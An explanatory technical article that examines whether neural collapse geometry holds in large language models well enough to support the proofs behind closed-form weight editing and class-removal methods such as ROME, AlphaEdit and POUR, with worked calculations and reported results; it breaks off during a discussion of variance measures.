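# Does neural collapse hold in large language models well enough to guide weight editing?

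## Neural collapse and closed-form weight editing

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in image classifiers when they are trained for long enough. The network comes to represent all images of one class by nearly the same vector, and the vectors for different classes spread out at equal angles. Closed-form weight editing methods change a trained network by calculating new weights from a formula, without training them further. The mathematical proofs for some of these formulas assume neural collapse or a related property of the network's geometry. Large language models learn a different task under different conditions, so a proof that holds for an image classifier may not hold for them.

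### The 2020 discovery

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described neural collapse after measuring three network architectures on seven standard image datasets. They studied the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network first makes no errors on its training images. Training can still lower the loss after that point, because the loss also penalizes correct answers given with too little confidence. During this phase, the network's internal representations of images in the same class cluster more tightly.

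An image classifier has two parts. A stack of layers turns the image into a vector, the feature $h$. A final linear layer, the head, then scores the classes. It holds one row of numbers for each class $c$, the head row $w_c$, and the score is the inner product of that row with the feature, usually plus a constant $b_c$. The class mean is the average feature of the $N_c$ examples in a class, and the global mean is the average of the $C$ class means:

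$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\mu_c .$$

Neural collapse consists of four properties, which the network approaches as training proceeds:

- NC1: features shrink to their class mean. The within-class variance, $\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\|h_i-\mu_c\|^2$, goes to zero relative to the squared distances between class means.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the global mean, form a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). The lengths $\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|$ become equal, and the cosine between any two of the vectors $\mu_c-\bar\mu$ approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
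- NC3: each head row lines up with its class mean, so that $w_c/\|w_c\| \to (\mu_c-\bar\mu)/\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|$.
- NC4: the head picks the class whose mean is nearest, so that $\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h+b_c)$ agrees with $\arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

NC4 follows from the other three because, among mean vectors of equal length, the one nearest to a feature also has the largest inner product with it.

A simplex ETF is a set of $C$ vectors of equal length that sum to zero, with the same angle between every pair. These requirements leave no freedom in the angle. Take vectors of length 1. Their sum is zero, so the squared length of the sum is zero too. That squared length equals $C$, from each vector paired with itself, plus $C(C-1)$ times the common cosine, from each vector paired with every other. The cosine must therefore be $-1/(C-1)$. With three classes it is $-1/2$, and the vectors lie in a plane,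 120 degrees apart:

```
            class 1
               |
               |
               o
             /   \
           /       \
     class 2       class 3
```

For three classes, suitable coordinates are (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). With four classes, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109 degrees apart. With a thousand classes, the angle is barely wider than a right angle. Each added class needs one more dimension.

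### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic training consists of predicting each token from the ones before it. This is classification with a very long list of classes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The input is the context, meaning all the tokens so far. The network turns the context into a feature $h$, and the output matrix (or unembedding matrix) holds a head row $w_c$ for each token. Their inner product is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

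$$z_c = w_c^\top h, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". If we treat "Seattle" as a single token, its class mean is the average of the features for all contexts that "Seattle" followed, whether the passage was about architecture, ice hockey or rain.

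The label is thus whichever token came next, and the same context can appear again with a different next token. To account for this, the theory in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) assigns each distinct context a probability distribution over next tokens, with zeros for tokens that never follow it. An image dataset would instead give each image one correct label.

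Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, the hidden state, for each position in the text and passes it up through a stack of layers. Layer $l$ adds two terms to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l} .$$

The term $a^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The term $m^l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Every layer reads the hidden state and adds to it, so researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last position is the feature that the model multiplies by the head rows.

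Fact editors work lower down, on the MLPs. An MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and editors change the second one, here called $W$. They treat $W$ as a lookup table in which the input vector $k$ is the key and the output vector $v = Wk$ is the value. Meng and colleagues chose this target after an experiment in which they added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored GPT-2 XL's internal vectors a few at a time to see which ones recovered the right answer. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They interpret the key as encoding the subject ("Space Needle") and the value as carrying what the model recalls about it.

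### Three editing jobs

Removing a class means making a classifier behave as though one of its labels had never existed. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into a forget set, which holds every example of the unwanted class, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The goal is to match a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The paper also points out that a network can stop predicting a class while its features still separate that class from the others, so a new classifier trained on those features will recover it. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits the features themselves. Its formula removes the component of every feature vector along the unwanted class's row in the classifier head, and the proof that this choice is optimal assumes neural collapse.

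Concept erasure is broader, because the concept need not be something the model outputs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines it as suppressing information about a concept in a representation while preserving the rest as far as possible. Gender is a typical target. For example, a developer may want a hiring model's internal vectors to contain no information about it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that shifts hidden states so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. The formula acts on the hidden states as they pass through the network, so the weights need not change.

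Model editing usually means changing a fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it as updating a specific fact while keeping unrelated knowledge intact. In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and the edit replaces the object. The standard demonstration replaces Seattle with Paris.

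A proof for one of these tasks may not hold for another, even though all the formulas alter vectors along chosen directions. A language model's classes are tokens, so removing the class "Seattle" would leave the model unable to name the city in any context, not just in answers about the Space Needle. A fact edit has to change the link between one subject and one object while leaving the model able to use both "Seattle" and "Paris" as before.

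### What a guarantee would promise

The usual way to alter a network is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in many small steps on new examples. A closed-form edit replaces those steps with one calculation. Rank-one model editing (ROME), the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, is a simple case. Let $k_*$ be the key for the Space Needle and $v_*$ a value that would make the model answer "Paris", and collect the keys of everything else the layer stores as the columns of a matrix $K$. ROME seeks the matrix $\hat W$ that sends $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible in squared error. With $S = KK^\top$, the solution is

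$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(S^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(S^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} .$$

$\hat W$ meets the first requirement because multiplying it by $k_*$ gives $Wk_*$ plus the added term's contribution, $v_* - Wk_*$, which sum to $v_*$. Finding $v_*$ takes an iterative search, but the weights change only through the formula. No complete list exists of what the layer stores, so the method estimates $S$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

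A full guarantee for such an edit would ensure that the target changes as requested and everything else stays the same. For a single matrix, this means $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and $\hat W k = Wk$ for every key $k$ that the editor wants to preserve. ROME satisfies the first condition exactly but only minimizes deviation from the second. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, which uses least squares to balance the two conditions, with a weighting that the user sets.

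Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, preserve existing outputs by confining the weight change to the null space of the preserved keys, the directions in which those keys have no component. They prove that this leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged. In practice, they take the preserved keys from about 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, the guarantee requires an exact null space, and a finite sample gives only an approximate one.

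An exact equation of this kind covers only one matrix and the keys chosen for it, but users care about what the model writes. Meng and colleagues therefore judge an edit by the model's behavior. After an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model should give the new answer when the question is rephrased (generalization), should not start saying that Kobe Bryant plays baseball (specificity), and should still write fluently. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. These results show that a formula can work well without an exact guarantee. But the check on unrelated facts is coarse, because the unedited model already got nearly three quarters of them wrong, and editing could remove a good deal of other knowledge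 without changing the score.

### The conditions for collapse

Some proofs do start from collapse, so it matters when a network can be expected to reach it. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which collapse traditionally appears, and language modelling violates all four. Their examples come from TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories on which they trained small language models.

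1. There are few classes. A simplex ETF of $C$ vectors fits into $d$ dimensions only if $C \le d+1$. The TinyStories vocabulary has 29,233 tokens, and the widest of the models had 1,024 dimensions. Among full-sized models, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 one of around 128,000.
2. The classes are balanced, with the same number of examples in each. Tokens in TinyStories occur 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000. A handful of very common tokens account for much of any text.
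3. The labels are unambiguous, so that identical or very similar inputs belong to the same class. Over half the sequences in TinyStories open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those. One and the same context therefore belongs to several classes.
4. Training continues past zero error. Most language models see their training data no more than a few times and stop long before that point. Ambiguous contexts put zero error out of reach in any case, since no model can be right every time about what follows the same four words.

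Without these conditions, the usual reasons for expecting collapse no longer apply, but a given model could still come close to it. Measurements so far are mixed. Wu and Papyan found that several of the properties strengthened as their models grew, while Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that in 13 of 14 pretrained models, 79–91% of the feature variance was among contexts with the same next token.

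A formula for editing a language model may therefore have a correct proof but doubtful premises. Anyone using it has to decide whether the premises describe their model closely enough to rely on the proof, both at the layer the formula changes and on the text the model will process in use. If they do not, the formula may still be worth trying, but the edit then has to be justified by testing the edited model.

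## Removing a class by projection: what the proof needs

POUR, a class-removal method that Le and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is the clearest example of a formula whose proof assumes neural collapse. The formula fits on one line and the proof uses little beyond inner products, so we can see which premise supports which part of the guarantee and calculate what happens to a prediction when a premise fails.

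### The projector

To remove class $u$, POUR takes that class's head row $w_u$ and deletes the component of every feature that points along it. Writing $\hat w = w_u/\|w_u\|$ for the row scaled to length 1,

$$P = I - \frac{w_u w_u^\top}{\|w_u\|^2} = I - \hat w\hat w^\top, \qquad Ph = h - (\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w .$$

The matrix $P$ is an orthogonal projector that sends $w_u$ to zero and leaves every vector perpendicular to $w_u$ unchanged. The edited network multiplies $Ph$, instead of $h$, by the head rows. Because $w_i^\top (Ph) = (Pw_i)^\top h$, an editor can get the same logits by projecting the head rows once and leaving the features alone. In that form, POUR is a closed-form edit to only the head matrix.

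Le and colleagues call this version POUR-P. A second version, POUR-D, fine-tunes the layers below the head on images of the unwanted class until their features match the projected ones. The optimality proof applies to POUR-P. When a network's head rows are not available, the method uses the class mean in place of $w_u$, which is harmless if NC3 holds, because the two then point the same way.

### Why a projected simplex is still a simplex

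The central step of the proof is that if we remove one vector from a simplex ETF and project the others onto the space perpendicular to it, they form a simplex ETF with one fewer class. For example, if we look at a regular tetrahedron from directly above one corner, the other three corners form an equilateral triangle.

The proof that Le and colleagues give takes unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_C$ with pairwise cosine $\beta = -1/(C-1)$ and removes $v_1$. Each remaining vector becomes $u_i = Pv_i = v_i - \beta v_1$. Three short calculations finish the argument:

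- Equal lengths: $\|u_i\|^2 = 1 - 2\beta^2 + \beta^2 = 1-\beta^2$, which is the same for every $i$.
- Equal angles: $u_i\cdot u_j = \beta - \beta^2$. Dividing by $1-\beta^2$ gives a cosine of $\beta/(1+\beta) = -1/(C-2)$, the right value for $C-1$ classes.
- Zero sum: the original vectors sum to zero, so $v_2,\dots,v_C$ sum to $-v_1$, and $P$ sends $-v_1$ to zero.

With $C=4$, the retained cosines go from $-1/3$ to $-1/2$ and the squared lengths from 1 to $8/9$. Suppose that the head rows equal the class means, as NC3 would have it up to scale. Removing class 1 then changes the logits as follows:

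| Input | Class 1 (removed) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_2$, before | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| $v_2$, after | 0 | 8/9 | −4/9 | −4/9 |
| $v_1$, before | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| $v_1$, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still classifies $v_2$ as class 2. The removed class has a logit of exactly 0 for every input, because $w_u^\top P = 0$. For $v_2$, zero is higher than the logits of the two wrong retained classes, so the removed class becomes the runner-up. With the logits in the table, its softmax probability rises from 15% to 21%.

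An input at the removed class's mean produces a four-way tie. Software that breaks ties by choosing the first class on the list would then answer "class 1", the class the edit was meant to remove. Real features do not sit exactly on the mean, and in an exact simplex this breaks the tie in favor of a retained class. The retained rows sum to $-w_1$, so the retained logits sum to $-w_1^\top Ph = 0$. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and beats the removed class, whose logit is 0.

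Without the zero sum, every retained logit can be negative, in which case the network predicts the removed class because its logit is 0. If the head adds a constant for each class, the removed class's logit is that constant instead of 0. Deleting the removed class's row from the head fixes this, since the network then cannot predict that class. The theorem does this implicitly by considering only predictions among the retained classes.

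### The theorem and its assumptions

Le and colleagues prove two statements about the projected network, one for the retained classes and one for the removed class. On the retained classes, choosing the nearest projected class mean is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule based on the projected features makes fewer errors on average. The retained class means also have the same arrangement, up to rotation and scale, as in a network retrained without the removed class, provided that the retrained network has collapsed too. For images of the removed class, the features shrink to the origin and all the retained logits go to zero, so the softmax gives every retained class equal probability.

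| Assumption | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training past zero error, ample capacity, cross-entropy loss with weight decay | Reasons to expect collapse | Collapse has to be measured |
| At least $C-1$ feature dimensions | Room for the simplex | No simplex of all classes exists |
| Class means form a simplex ETF, and head rows align with them | The smaller simplex; the row can stand in for the mean | Retained logits move by different amounts, and part of the removed class's mean survives |
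| Balanced classes | Nearest mean is the best guess | Common classes deserve a larger region |
| Round Gaussian spread, equal for all classes | Ordinary distance is the right measure | Distance has to allow for the shape of the spread |
| Retained rows aligned with the projected means and equal in length | The head applies the nearest-mean rule | Longer rows have an advantage |
| Within-class variance goes to zero | Removed-class features reach the origin | Leftover noise produces definite guesses |

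The proof uses the Gaussian assumptions when it applies Bayes' rule. With balanced classes, the best guess is the class whose distribution is densest at the feature $h$. For a round Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$, the log density is $-\|h-v_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant that all classes share, so the densest class is the one with the nearest mean. If class $i$ made up a fraction $\pi_i$ of the data, the rule would add $\log \pi_i$ to that class's log density, and a feature halfway between a common class and a rare one would be assigned to the common one. This correction matters less as $\sigma$ shrinks, because the distance term grows. Imbalance does more harm by changing the geometry. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, unbalanced classes can collapse to means with unequal angles, and then the projected vectors need not form a simplex.

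After the projection, features of the removed class are still noisy, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each remaining direction. A retained row of length $\kappa$ turns this noise into a logit with standard deviation $\kappa\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 20$, the logit's standard deviation is 1, which is enough to make some retained classes several times as probable as others. The low-variance limit therefore gives even predictions across the retained classes only if $\kappa\sigma$ becomes small, not just $\sigma$. In the limit that Le and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, the head rows grow without bound during the terminal phase, so the clusters would have to tighten faster than the rows lengthen.

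Spreading predictions evenly over the remaining classes is also a questionable target. The stated goal of removal is to match a network that never saw the class, and such a network would probably label many dogs as cats rather than spread its guesses over cats, trucks and airplanes. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared POUR-P with ten networks retrained without one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling and equals 1 for identical geometry. On the retained classes POUR-P scored 0.915, at the lower edge of the range that retrained networks reach with one another (0.914 to 0.936). On the removed class it scored 0.627, well below their range of 0.777 to 0.836. The theorem's claim about the retained classes thus describes this network fairly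 well, but the network represents the removed class differently from a retrained one.

### How far each logit moves

The effect of the projection on any one logit is easy to calculate, with or without collapse. For a retained class $i$,

$$w_i^\top Ph - w_i^\top h = -(w_i\cdot\hat w)\,(\hat w\cdot h).$$

The factor $w_i\cdot\hat w$ measures how much the retained row overlaps with the removed direction, and $\hat w\cdot h$ measures how strongly the input points in that direction. A logit changes a lot only if both factors are large.

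In a simplex ETF with rows of length $\kappa$, the overlap is $-\kappa/(C-1)$ for every retained class, so every retained logit changes by the same amount, $\kappa(\hat w\cdot h)/(C-1)$. In the four-class example, this change is $-1/9$, which takes class 2 from 1 to 8/9 and classes 3 and 4 from −1/3 to −4/9. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change a softmax, so the relative probabilities of the retained classes are unchanged for every input, not only for the class means.

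This result is reassuring, but it also limits what POUR-P adds. If the geometry is exact, the projection gives the same answers as deleting the unwanted row from the head, so any advantage it has must lie in the features. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that, in a collapsed model, changing only the classifier can bring accuracy on the removed class close to zero and preserve accuracy on the rest.

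When the angles are unequal, the logits move by different amounts, and a correct prediction can become a wrong one. Take three rows of length 1: $u$, which we remove, and $r$ and $s$, which we keep. Let their cosines be $u\cdot r = 0.6$, $u\cdot s = -0.3$ and $r\cdot s = 0.5$. Such rows exist: $u = (1, 0, 0)$, $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $s \approx (-0.3, 0.85, 0.43)$ will do. Now give the network an input whose feature is exactly $r$:

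| Class | Logit before | Change | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (removed) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| $r$ (correct) | 1 | −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36 | 0.64 |
| $s$ | 0.5 | +0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18 | 0.68 |

Before the edit, the network predicted $r$ by a wide margin. Afterwards it predicts $s$, although the input was a perfect example of $r$ and the edit was not meant to affect $r$. The prediction changes because much of what identified $r$ lay along $u$. In general, the prediction flips from $r$ to $s$ when $((w_r-w_s)\cdot\hat w)(\hat w\cdot h)$ exceeds the original margin between the two logits. Here the product is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the margin was 0.5. An upper bound on the product gives a guarantee that does not require neural collapse.

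The same algebra holds for any linear head, including the output matrix of a language model. Removing one token without disturbing the retained predictions requires only that its row have the same inner product with every other row. For the formula to be safe for any token the user might pick, all pairs of rows must have the same inner product, and at most $d+1$ distinct rows can satisfy that in $d$ dimensions. Language models typically have far more tokens than that, so the formula cannot be safe for all of them.

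One response to unequal angles is to remove a different direction. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) introduces DAMP, a closed-form method that removes only the part of a class's direction that the prototypes of the retained classes do not explain. In the three-row example, that is the part of $u$ perpendicular to both $r$ and $s$, which has length 0.4. Projecting it out leaves the logits of $r$ and $s$ unchanged for every input. But an input equal to $u$ still has a logit of 0.84 for $u$, against 0.6 for $r$, so the original head would still predict the removed class. DAMP applies its projections at several depths and scales them by layer, which a one-layer example cannot capture. The example does show that fully protecting the retained classes leaves most of $u$ in place, because most of $u$ lies in directions those classes also use.

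### POUR's results

Le and colleagues tested POUR-P on image classifiers, the image-text model CLIP and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image. Accuracy is in percent. The segmentation rows give intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area.

| Test | Removed class, before → after | Retained classes, before → after |
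|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 → 0 | 94.5 → 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.0 → 0 | 77.7 → 77.7 |
| PathMNIST (tissue images), external test set | 97.5 → 0 | 87.1 → 87.4 |
| CLIP, goldfish | 94 → 14 | 67.4 → 69.2 |
| CLIP, European fire salamander | 94 → 22 | 67.4 → 67.3 |
| Segmentation, dog | 91.0 → 0 | 77.8 → 71.5 |
| Segmentation, cat | 93.6 → 0 | 77.5 → 70.1 |
| Segmentation, bicycle | 41.3 → 0 | 79.0 → 77.6 |

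On the first three datasets, the results look as the theorem predicts, with accuracy falling to zero on the removed class and barely changing on the others. To support the theorem's premises, Le and colleagues show that the mean angle between head rows is almost exactly the ideal one, but individual pairs could still be far from it. The zero accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, because the edit fixes the removed class's logit at zero. The model can then predict that class only if every retained class has a negative logit, whatever information the features still contain.

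The features still contain the removed class. POUR-P leaves the encoder, the stack of layers that computes the features, unchanged, so Le and colleagues omit its scores on most of their representation measures. They do report results for an attack that tries to tell from the features whether an image was in the training set. On CIFAR-100 it succeeded 62% of the time both before and after the edit. In the test by Yong and colleagues, accuracy on the removed class fell from 98.65% to 0, but the edited network fell outside the range of the retrained networks on all four measures of how it represents that class. Removing the class from the encoder requires POUR-D or another method that changes the encoder, but POUR-D lowers accuracy on the retained classes more than POUR-P does, to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% on CIFAR-100.

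CLIP is further from the theorem's setting. It classifies a picture by comparing its feature with the vectors that a text encoder produces for the class names. To remove "goldfish", Le and colleagues projected the name's vector out of the image features. Accuracy on goldfish dropped to 14%, and for four other animals it ended between 6% and 22%. The remaining accuracy could be explained by the fact that the removed name always scores 0, which still wins if every other name scores below 0. Suppose "goldfish" scores 0.30 on a picture, the next name scores 0.22, and the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8. After the projection, the next name scores 0.22 − 0.8 × 0.30 = −0.02, so "goldfish" still beats it with 0. Whether this happened in CLIP depends on its actual cosines, but equal negative cosines between the names would have ruled it out.

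In segmentation, projection removed the class completely or nearly so, but scores on the retained classes fell. Removing dog lowered their average by 6.3 points and removing cat by 7.4, compared with 2.5 for bottle, 1.6 for chair and 1.4 for bicycle. The shift formula suggests that this is because dogs and cats resemble each other and the other animals in the dataset, so their rows probably overlap more with retained rows than the bicycle row does. Le and colleagues report only averages over the retained classes, so it is not certain that scores for the other animals fell most. But such different losses from five removals in the same kind of network are hard to reconcile with equal angles, under which the choice of class would not matter.

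### Removing several classes at once

The same reasoning extends to a group of classes. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked what it costs to make several removed classes indistinguishable from one another using one fixed linear map. Such a map has to erase every difference between their class means. Let $U$ be the space that these differences span, $P_U$ the projector onto it and $W_R$ the matrix of retained head rows. If the retained features have equal average squared size in every direction, the summed squared change in the retained logits is on average at least

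$$\|P_U W_R^\top\|_F^2 ,$$

the total squared length of the retained rows' components inside $U$. This is the shift formula again, squared, averaged over inputs and added up over the retained classes.

An exact simplex makes the minimum zero. For removed classes $a$ and $b$ and a retained class $i$, we have $v_i\cdot(v_a-v_b) = \beta-\beta = 0$, so the differences between removed classes are perpendicular to every retained row. In trained networks, however, Cai and colleagues found that these differences lay almost entirely inside the space spanned by the retained rows, across five datasets of objects, faces and voices. Their geometric prediction closely matched the measured damage, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. The networks were classifiers with roughly 100 to 200 classes, which is much closer to the theorem's setting than any language model.

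POUR-P did not separate the two groups cleanly in their tests either. After it removed 20 classes from a CIFAR-100 network, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the features) could still tell those 20 apart with 99.9% accuracy. Cai and colleagues avoid the minimum damage by making the edit depend on the input. Their method compares the highest score among the removed classes with the highest among the retained ones, and applies the projection mainly when a removed class is ahead. On voice recordings with ten speakers removed, a probe retrained on the edited features identified the retained speakers with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 80.9% when they applied the same projection to every input. The method depends on the head to identify inputs from the removed classes, but it does not require equal angles.

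### Weaker collapse and removal without retained data

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) directly compares the degree of collapse with the success of removal. Its method trains a small extra network to rewrite the features, so it is not a closed-form edit. One version uses images of the retained classes to keep those classes in place. The other has no such images and relies on collapse, treating each head row as the location of its class, so that 100 rows can replace a whole training set.

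The paper measured collapse in three image classifiers before removing any class. Stronger collapse means a lower NC1 score and higher NC3 and NC4 scores. The NC4 score is the share of training images for which the head and the nearest-mean rule predict the same class.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.21 | 2.08 | 7.86 |
| NC3 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| NC4 | 99.96% | 99.08% | 93.55% |
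| Retained accuracy, with retained images | 93.5% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| Retained accuracy, without them | 93.2% | 69.3% | 51.6% |
| Removed-class accuracy, without them | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Relying on collapse lowers retained accuracy more where the collapse is weaker, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet figure is uncertain because a second set of runs without retained images reached 54.6%, which would reduce the drop to about 4 points. The three cases also differ in network, number of classes and number of classes removed (1, 5 and 10), so weaker collapse may not be the only cause.

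In the CIFAR-10 column, the head and the nearest-mean rule agree on practically every image, but the head's rows align with the class means only to 0.82. If we read that score as a cosine, projecting out a class's row would leave $\sqrt{1-0.82^2}$, or 57%, of the length of its mean. Near-perfect agreement (NC4) therefore does not establish that a head row is a good substitute for the class mean, as POUR-P requires.

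To isolate the effect of poor substitutes, Almudévar and Ortega added random noise to the head rows and repeated the removal. At the highest noise level, accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 71.5%, and accuracy on the removed class fell from 6.4% to 1.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.6% to 44.2%, while accuracy on the removed classes rose only from 1.1% to 6.0%. Measuring accuracy only on the removed classes would have missed nearly all of the damage.

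## Measuring collapse without false positives

To find out whether a proof like POUR's applies to a particular language model, we have to measure each property of neural collapse. Several of the standard metrics can be close to ideal in a network that has not collapsed. Abrahao withdrew an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* after an audit found that some of its main results came from the measurements rather than the models, and the 2026 version documents the errors.

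### Choosing the classes, the layer and the text

The classes depend on the planned edit. If the edit removes a token, a class is the set of contexts that the token followed. If it erases a concept, a class is the set of contexts that share an attribute, such as a female subject. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) groups its examples this way, by underlying attribute instead of next token. Token categories, such as verbs or names, fall between single tokens and concepts. Abrahao formed ten categories per model by running k-means, an algorithm that searches for tight clusters, on the class means. Abrahao then repeated the analysis with 20 and 50 clusters and with parts of speech. Parts of speech are safer for showing that a model groups similar tokens together, because k-means finds fairly tight clusters in almost any data.

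Collapse should be measured at the layer the formula acts on, which for POUR-P is the layer whose output the head multiplies. Abrahao took most measurements one layer earlier. Repeating one analysis at the final layer gave similar results in three of four models, but in GPT-2 a few extreme coordinates dominated the final-layer features, so even neighboring layers can give different results.

Measurements on training text show whether training produced collapse, and repeating them on held-out text shows whether the geometry extends to the inputs the model will receive in use. Wu and Papyan computed class means on training text and tested the nearest-mean rule on validation text.

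### Setting a minimum count

The next step is to compute each class's mean and then, in a second pass over the text, its within-class variance. Rare tokens distort both. A token that occurs once has a measured variance of exactly zero, because its only feature is its own mean, so it looks perfectly collapsed. Errors in the means also push classes apart. If the contexts are independent, the measured squared distance between two class means is on average too large by

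$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{N_c}+\frac{\sigma_{c'}^2}{N_{c'}} .$$

Suppose each class's variance is ten times the true squared distance between class means. With 50 examples per class, the measured squared distance is 40% too large, and with five examples it is five times the true value. Both overestimates make the classes look more collapsed than they are.

Abrahao kept only tokens that occurred at least 50 times as the next token. On the validation part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, about 500 to 560 tokens per model met this threshold. On 50,000 training sequences, 24,000 to 26,000 did. Results from such a sample do not cover the remaining tokens, which can distort later analyses that include them. The withdrawn version included a detector for unfamiliar documents, based on distances to category centers, that scored 0.91–0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.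 But only about 500 tokens had a computed distance, and every other token received a default value. The detector scored well because unfamiliar documents contained more tokens with the default value. On covered tokens alone, it scored 0.36–0.45, below chance.

### Within-class variance

The original measure of NC1 compares two covariance matrices, one for the spread within classes ($\Sigma_W$) and one for the spread of the class means ($\Sigma_B$), through $\frac{1}{C}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced a simpler measure, class-distance normalized variance (CDNV):

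$$V_{c,c'} = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2} .$$

A model's CDNV score is the average over all pairs of classes, and it reaches zero only when every class has shrunk to a point. In image experiments, the two measures behaved in essentially the same way. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that CDNV also takes less computation, since the amount needed grows only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

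Classes can be well separated even when their CDNV is high. If two class means are at distance 1 and each class has a total variance of 10 spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the CDNV is 10, which is far from collapse. But the standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.1, so a feature must be five standard deviations from its own mean, toward the other, before it is nearer to the other mean. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats nearest-mean separability as a weaker form of collapse. A proof that needs the variance itself to vanish, as POUR's does for the removed class, cannot rely on separability.

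Wu and Papyan used a variant that divides CDNV by an extra factor of $\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2$, to give more weight to pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. This makes the variant depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving every head row leaves the model's predictions and standard CDNV unchanged, but cuts the variant to a quarter of its value. The earlier version of Abrahao's paper used this variant and reported that within-category variance improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. A factor of 64 came from the width of the vectors, which rises from 512 to 4,096 dimensions. Under the standard definition, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. A check with part-of-speech categories seemed to confirm the improvement, but it used the same variant and so had the same error. Wu and Papyan's finding that variance falls as models get wider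 could have a similar cause, since their class means also grow longer with width.

For comparing models, Abrahao recommends splitting the total variance into three parts that add up exactly. Let $m_k$ be the average feature of category $k$, counting every occurrence, $M_k$ the number of occurrences in it, and $m$ the average over all occurrences. The parts measure the spread within each token, the spread among the tokens of a category (token identity), and the spread between categories:

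$$T_{\text{within}}=\sum_c N_c\,\sigma_c^2,\qquad T_{\text{identity}}=\sum_c N_c\,\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2,\qquad T_{\text{between}}=\sum_k M_k\,\|m_k-m\|^2 .$$

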